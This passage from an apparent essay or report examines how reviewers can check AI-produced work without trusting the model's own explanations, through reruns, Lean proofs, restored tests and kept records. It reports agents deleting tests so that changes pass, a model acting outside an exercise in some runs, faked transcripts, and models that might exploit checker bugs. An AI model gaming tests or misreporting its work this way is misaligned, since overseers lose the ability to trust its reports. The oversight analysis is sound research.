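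Starting a rerun late in the transcript distorts the results in a different way. If the payment agent has already disabled two tests, every copy begins with that history and may delete the third mainly to continue the pattern. The reviewer can start earlier, but the runs then take longer and diverge more, so fewer of them reach that decision.

The reviewer also needs the original model, and a newer one is a poor substitute. When Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to action 67, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. Someone who had only Opus 5 would conclude that the attack was very unlikely. The transcript must also be accurate, and it may not be, since METR found faked records in the Hugging Face investigation.

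### Why Anthropic still trusts the model's words most

Resampling and activation tools don't depend on the model knowing or honestly reporting its reasons, yet Anthropic trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more. Researchers have more experience with these, and Anthropic argues that the other methods are sensitive to how researchers carry them out and leave more room for interpretation. Its own results support this argument. From action 67, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs by one measure, but went ahead in about 77% by another that covered only the next turn. Adding a neutral sentence to the start of the research model's reasoning raised its rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%.

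Reruns can also only test explanations that somebody has thought of. The researchers knew to try changing certificates and company names because the models had written about simulations and real companies. A run of almost 1,900 actions contains far too many facts to change one by one, and the chain of thought is the obvious place to look for ones worth testing.

These are good reasons to start with the model's words, but not to rely on them alone to decide whether a stated reason mattered. Comparing an original transcript with an edited one is less sensitive to grading errors than measuring a single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient usually misjudges both versions in the same direction. With the deleted test, the chain of thought might lead the reviewer to suspect the timeouts, but the 200 reruns would be better evidence of how much they mattered.

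## What can a reviewer do without any account from the model?

A reviewer can check some work without knowing who made it or why. The clearest case is a formal proof, which Hales (2026) describes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* as a mathematical proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people normally leave the checking to a program called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians.

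### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In Lean, a statement describes exactly what counts as a proof of it, and a proof is an object that fits the description. To prove that every multiple of 4 is even, for example, a proof has to supply, for any number n = 4k, a number j with n = 2j. The obvious choice is j = 2k. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program that applies the rules of logic and little else, then confirms that 2 × 2k equals 4k. If the proof supplied j = 3k instead, the kernel would reject it, however persuasive the author's comments were.

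A proof of a research theorem in Lean has a very large number of steps, many of which cite theorems that Lean has already checked. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains nearly 300,000 such theorems. The result of the check depends only on the text of the proof, not on who or what wrote it.

Until recently, few proofs received this treatment because people had to translate them by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's models formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026 and could do it in 30 hours by November. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. The errors were minor and correctable, but human referees had presumably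 missed them.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known hypothesis in computer science about the 3-SAT problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. The hypothesis held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

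Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The O hides a constant, but the fraction multiplying n still shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c that a defender of the hypothesis might name. It shrinks slowly. If we ignore the constant and take logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 for n = 2¹⁶, 0.5 for n = 2²⁵⁶ and about 0.06 for n = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

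Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that the algorithm that achieves this bound just tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. The theorem is true and overturns a central assumption of the field, but it doesn't help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem faster. Someone who reads only the headline could easily conclude that it does.

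With its paper, OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended weaker result. Nobody had to ask the model what it meant, partly because people had stated the hypothesis precisely in 1999. For a famous problem, the reviewer can write down the statement first and then check whether the model's proof fits it.

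With Anthropic's refutation, a reviewer can learn even less by questioning a human author. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Hexagon, which hosts the paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

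### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof assistant can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean seem to express Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

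Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the statement can then be proved. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately put such a mistake into a statement of the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equality with a subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0. The proof passed all six kernel checks, which was the correct result because the statement as written is true.

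Checked code can fail to cover a paper's main result without anyone intending to mislead. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume that the check covered the result in the title.

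Even specialists get statements wrong. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand, without their proofs, and reviewed every statement in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for discrepancies and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven more cases the formalisation was fine, but the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. So models can help with this part of the review too, as long as somebody checks what they find.

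Browning and colleagues found that some papers relied on conventions that experts in the area take for granted, such as which of several definitions of a "solution" to an equation applies. When they couldn't tell what a theorem meant, they wrote to the people who had proved it, and they thank twelve mathematicians for answering. When a model produces a new theorem, there may be nobody to ask. The reviewer can still choose the reading they need and check whether the proof covers it, which is often more useful than asking what was intended.

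Reading the statement can itself be a big job. Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This makes sense for a classification, because a badly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. Such evidence would not help against a misstatement like Karazoupis's.

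Running the check also takes care. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones, and recommends a stricter procedure for both than the check marks users see in everyday work. Even without malice, a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted may find a flaw in the checker, and Lean had a bug in its kernel as recently as 2026.

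### Knowing why a proof works

A Lean check also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that they do not correspond. A model that translates an argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a step. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying a different argument, possibly a wrong one.

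Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but a mathematician can still compare one theorem with one formal statement, as Szeider did.

Many mathematicians care more about the explanation of a result than about whether it is true. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed that September by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that a solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because nobody could find one without it. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. In their view, AI companies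 that treat solutions as a benchmark pursue solutions without the insight, and they fear that mass-produced true-or-false answers will suppress new ideas rather than encourage them.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, for instance when proofs grew too long for any one person to absorb. It may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces, and Nguyen doesn't see this as necessarily a fault.

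Human readers, too, can check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student verifying every step of a handwritten proof. Fortnow's advisor didn't want the details and asked for the intuition, but Fortnow "had nothing". A person who has worked through the steps still has their own reason to believe the theorem. By contrast, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority.

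After the October refutation, people wrote new proofs without having to learn how OpenAI's model had found its algorithm, which suggests that people can build the understanding afterwards. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that gave up the best bound for the sake of simplicity, and Fortnow recommends that newcomers start with O'Donnell's. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass had used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches, though they describe the main ideas as their own.

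Naur thought a new team could revive a dead program only by rebuilding its theory, and these mathematicians did something similar for a proof. That took some of the best people in the field, working on one of its most famous questions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Most of the 722 papers will attract far less attention. A reviewer who only wants to use one of their theorems doesn't need the explanation if somebody has checked the formal statement, but anyone who wants to extend the theorem must work out the explanation or wait for others to do so.

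### Software rarely has a complete specification

A formal statement of a theorem fixes exactly what the proof must achieve. In software, a specification describes precisely what a program should do, but most programs have only a partial one, spread over tickets, tests, contracts and people's memories. Programmers can also prove things about code, and a proof that the payment service never charges twice for one order would be useful. But somebody has to define "one order" and describe how the bank behaves when a connection drops, and the proof holds only if they get both right.

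Most teams rely on tests instead, which can show a good deal about how the retry limit works. The reviewer can simulate a bank that always fails and count the attempts to see whether the limit of three includes the first one. The reviewer can also simulate a bank that takes the money and then loses the connection, to see whether the customer pays twice.

The deleted test is the easiest part to investigate, because version control still has it. The reviewer can restore it and run it against the code from before and after the change, several times each, since it may fail only now and then:

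| Old code | New code | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The change broke something that the test protected |
| Fails | Fails | The test or the service was already broken |
| Passes | Passes | The change gave no reason to delete the test |
| Fails | Passes | The change fixed the failure, so the test was worth keeping |

In the second case, the reviewer still has to find out whether the test or the service is at fault. The whole check takes perhaps ten minutes, and its result is more reliable than any statement from the agent about whether the test was obsolete.

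A reviewer can't determine by testing whether three attempts is the right number. If each attempt fails with probability 0.2, independently of the others, then five attempts all fail in 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 of cases and three in 0.2³ = 0.008. Per million payments, cutting the attempts from five to three raises the number that never go through from 320 to 8,000. This estimate is useful, but it assumes that failures are independent, and during an outage they are not. The company has to decide whether 7,680 more lost payments are worse than extra load on the bank or a fine for breaking its rules.

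Code can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. For a research update in August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. The changes that passed the tests would have needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, mostly because they lacked tests and documentation or were badly formatted.

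METR's second comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used a standard set of programming tasks that software grades automatically. METR asked active maintainers of three of the projects to review the code as they would any proposed change. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers sometimes rejecting good human work. Some solutions broke other code or didn't fully solve the problem, and others were of poor quality.

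Both comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, and the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would have. Current models presumably do better. The comparisons still give reviewers reason not to accept the agent's change merely because every remaining test passes, particularly when the agent has just deleted a test.

### Finding the reasons in documents

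Where tests no longer help, the reviewer can look for the reasons in what people have written. Given what Sun and colleagues found, the reviewer will need to combine the issue tracker, the commit history and the discussions around them, and some reasons will still be missing.

For work by a model, it matters who wrote the document and when. A letter from the bank, dated last month, that caps attempts at three is independent evidence that three is right. A commit message that mentions such a cap may come from the agent itself, and would then need the same checking as the agent's other explanations. Agents now write a lot of the text in issue trackers and commit histories, so a reason that appears in three places may be a single guess that was copied.

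The bank's letter can justify the limit, but it doesn't show that the agent read it. The log of opened files is worth checking first. If the letter is among those files, the agent may have based the limit on it, but if the agent never had access to the letter, the reviewer can rule that out. If the agent never wrote down the alternatives it rejected, the reviewer will have to compare three attempts with those alternatives afresh.

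### Rules that require someone who can answer

Reviewers can also require a person to take the missing author's place. Several open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, have written such rules. LLVM, a set of tools that many programming languages use to turn source code into working programs, adopted its policy in early 2026. Contributors may use AI tools, but they must read and review the output before they ask anyone else to. They count as its authors and should be able to answer questions about it during review. The policy is meant to protect maintainers' time, which is scarce and which a contributor can now use up with almost no effort.

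Other projects have drawn the line elsewhere:

| Project | AI-written contributions | Does the rule require a person who can answer? |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Allowed once the contributor has reviewed them | Yes, contributors should be able to answer questions during review |
| Linux kernel | Allowed with disclosure, and only a human may sign them off | Yes, contributors must understand and be able to defend what they submit |
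| Fedora | Allowed, with disclosure of substantial use | Partly, since the contributor takes responsibility for the work |
| Gentoo | Forbidden since 2024 | The question doesn't arise |

A contributor can accept responsibility for a change without being able to explain it. Only the stricter rule of LLVM and the Linux kernel, that contributors must be able to answer questions about their changes, helps a reviewer who wants to know what the deleted test protected. Even that rule is hard to enforce in a written review, because a contributor can pass the reviewer's question to a model and paste back the reply.

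A dispute in November 2025 shows what the rules are meant to prevent. A contributor proposed adding more than 13,000 lines of AI-generated code to the OCaml compiler to help programmers find errors in running programs. In the public discussion on GitHub, someone asked why some of the files named another developer, Mark Shinwell, as their author. The contributor replied that the AI had decided to name him and that they had not questioned it.

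Gabriel Scherer, one of the maintainers, closed the proposal. Nobody had discussed the design with the project beforehand, the maintainers had too few people to review so much code, and in Scherer's experience AI-written code is more tiring to review than human code. The false credit also raised the question of whether the model had copied someone's work. The contributor said the code worked, and it may have. But the maintainers would have had to maintain it for years, and the contributor, the only person they could ask about it, had already been unable to answer a simple question about the names at the top of the files.

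### How well people understand code they made with AI

Such rules assume that people who produce code with AI can understand it well enough to defend it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment at Anthropic. They had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, complete tasks with a software library they hadn't used before. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors.

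Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts, or asked follow-up questions about the code it had given them, did much better than those who let it do the work. The experiment was small and used an unfamiliar library, and an engineer who knows the payment service well would start from a better position. But these programmers were at least working through the task with a chat assistant. Someone who gives an agent a task and gets back a finished change two hours later has had fewer chances to learn about it.

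A company that wants someone to be answerable for a change should therefore check that the engineer who submits it can explain it. Before the review begins, the reviewer could ask the engineer in conversation what the deleted test protected and what happens after the third failure. An engineer who can't answer should find out before anyone else spends time on the code.

This takes time that companies may not have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. That is somewhat reassuring, but a team reverts a change when somebody notices that it caused trouble, so the revert rate is weak evidence about faults that nobody has found yet, or about code that works but that nobody at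 the firm can explain. If reviewers' hours stayed the same, each change got about half as much human attention as before.

### Keeping the prompts with the code

An easier precaution is to store the prompts and the transcript with the change. In February 2026, the company Entire released a tool that does this automatically, linking each commit to the session that produced it. A reviewer could then read the original instructions, such as "get the tests passing by tonight", a year later, even if the engineer has left and the model is no longer available.

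The prompts are the most dependable part of the record of an agent's work. They contain what a person asked for, which is often the closest thing to an intent behind the change. The log of commands and results is nearly as dependable, as long as the software recorded it and not the agent. A reviewer should be more cautious about the stored chain of thought, because it may leave out what determined a choice. With a complete record, a reviewer can also rerun the agent from an earlier point, as long as the original model still exists.

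Developers may be reluctant to publish such records, which can contain passwords, customers' data or trade secrets. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released prompts for only ten of its October results. For the same ten, OpenAI also released what it called reasoning traces, which Leech and colleagues describe as compressed summaries of the model's attempts. If a theorem has a Lean proof, the missing records matter mostly to people curious about how the model found it. The payment service has no formal proof, so its owners have more reason to insist on keeping all the records, at least inside the company.

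### Machine evidence in court

Courts have a similar problem, because they normally test testimony by cross-examining the witness, and they can't cross-examine a program. In August 2025, the body that drafts the rules of evidence for US federal courts published a proposed Rule 707. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The judge could admit the output only if it met the existing standard for expert testimony. It would have to help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

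The public comment period ended in February 2026. The rule still needs the Supreme Court's approval, and Congress can block it, so it can't take effect before December 2027. If it takes effect, a party that relies on a program's estimate of a car's speed would have to show that such estimates are usually right and that the program had adequate data on the crash in question. The program's explanation of how it reached the estimate would not be enough.
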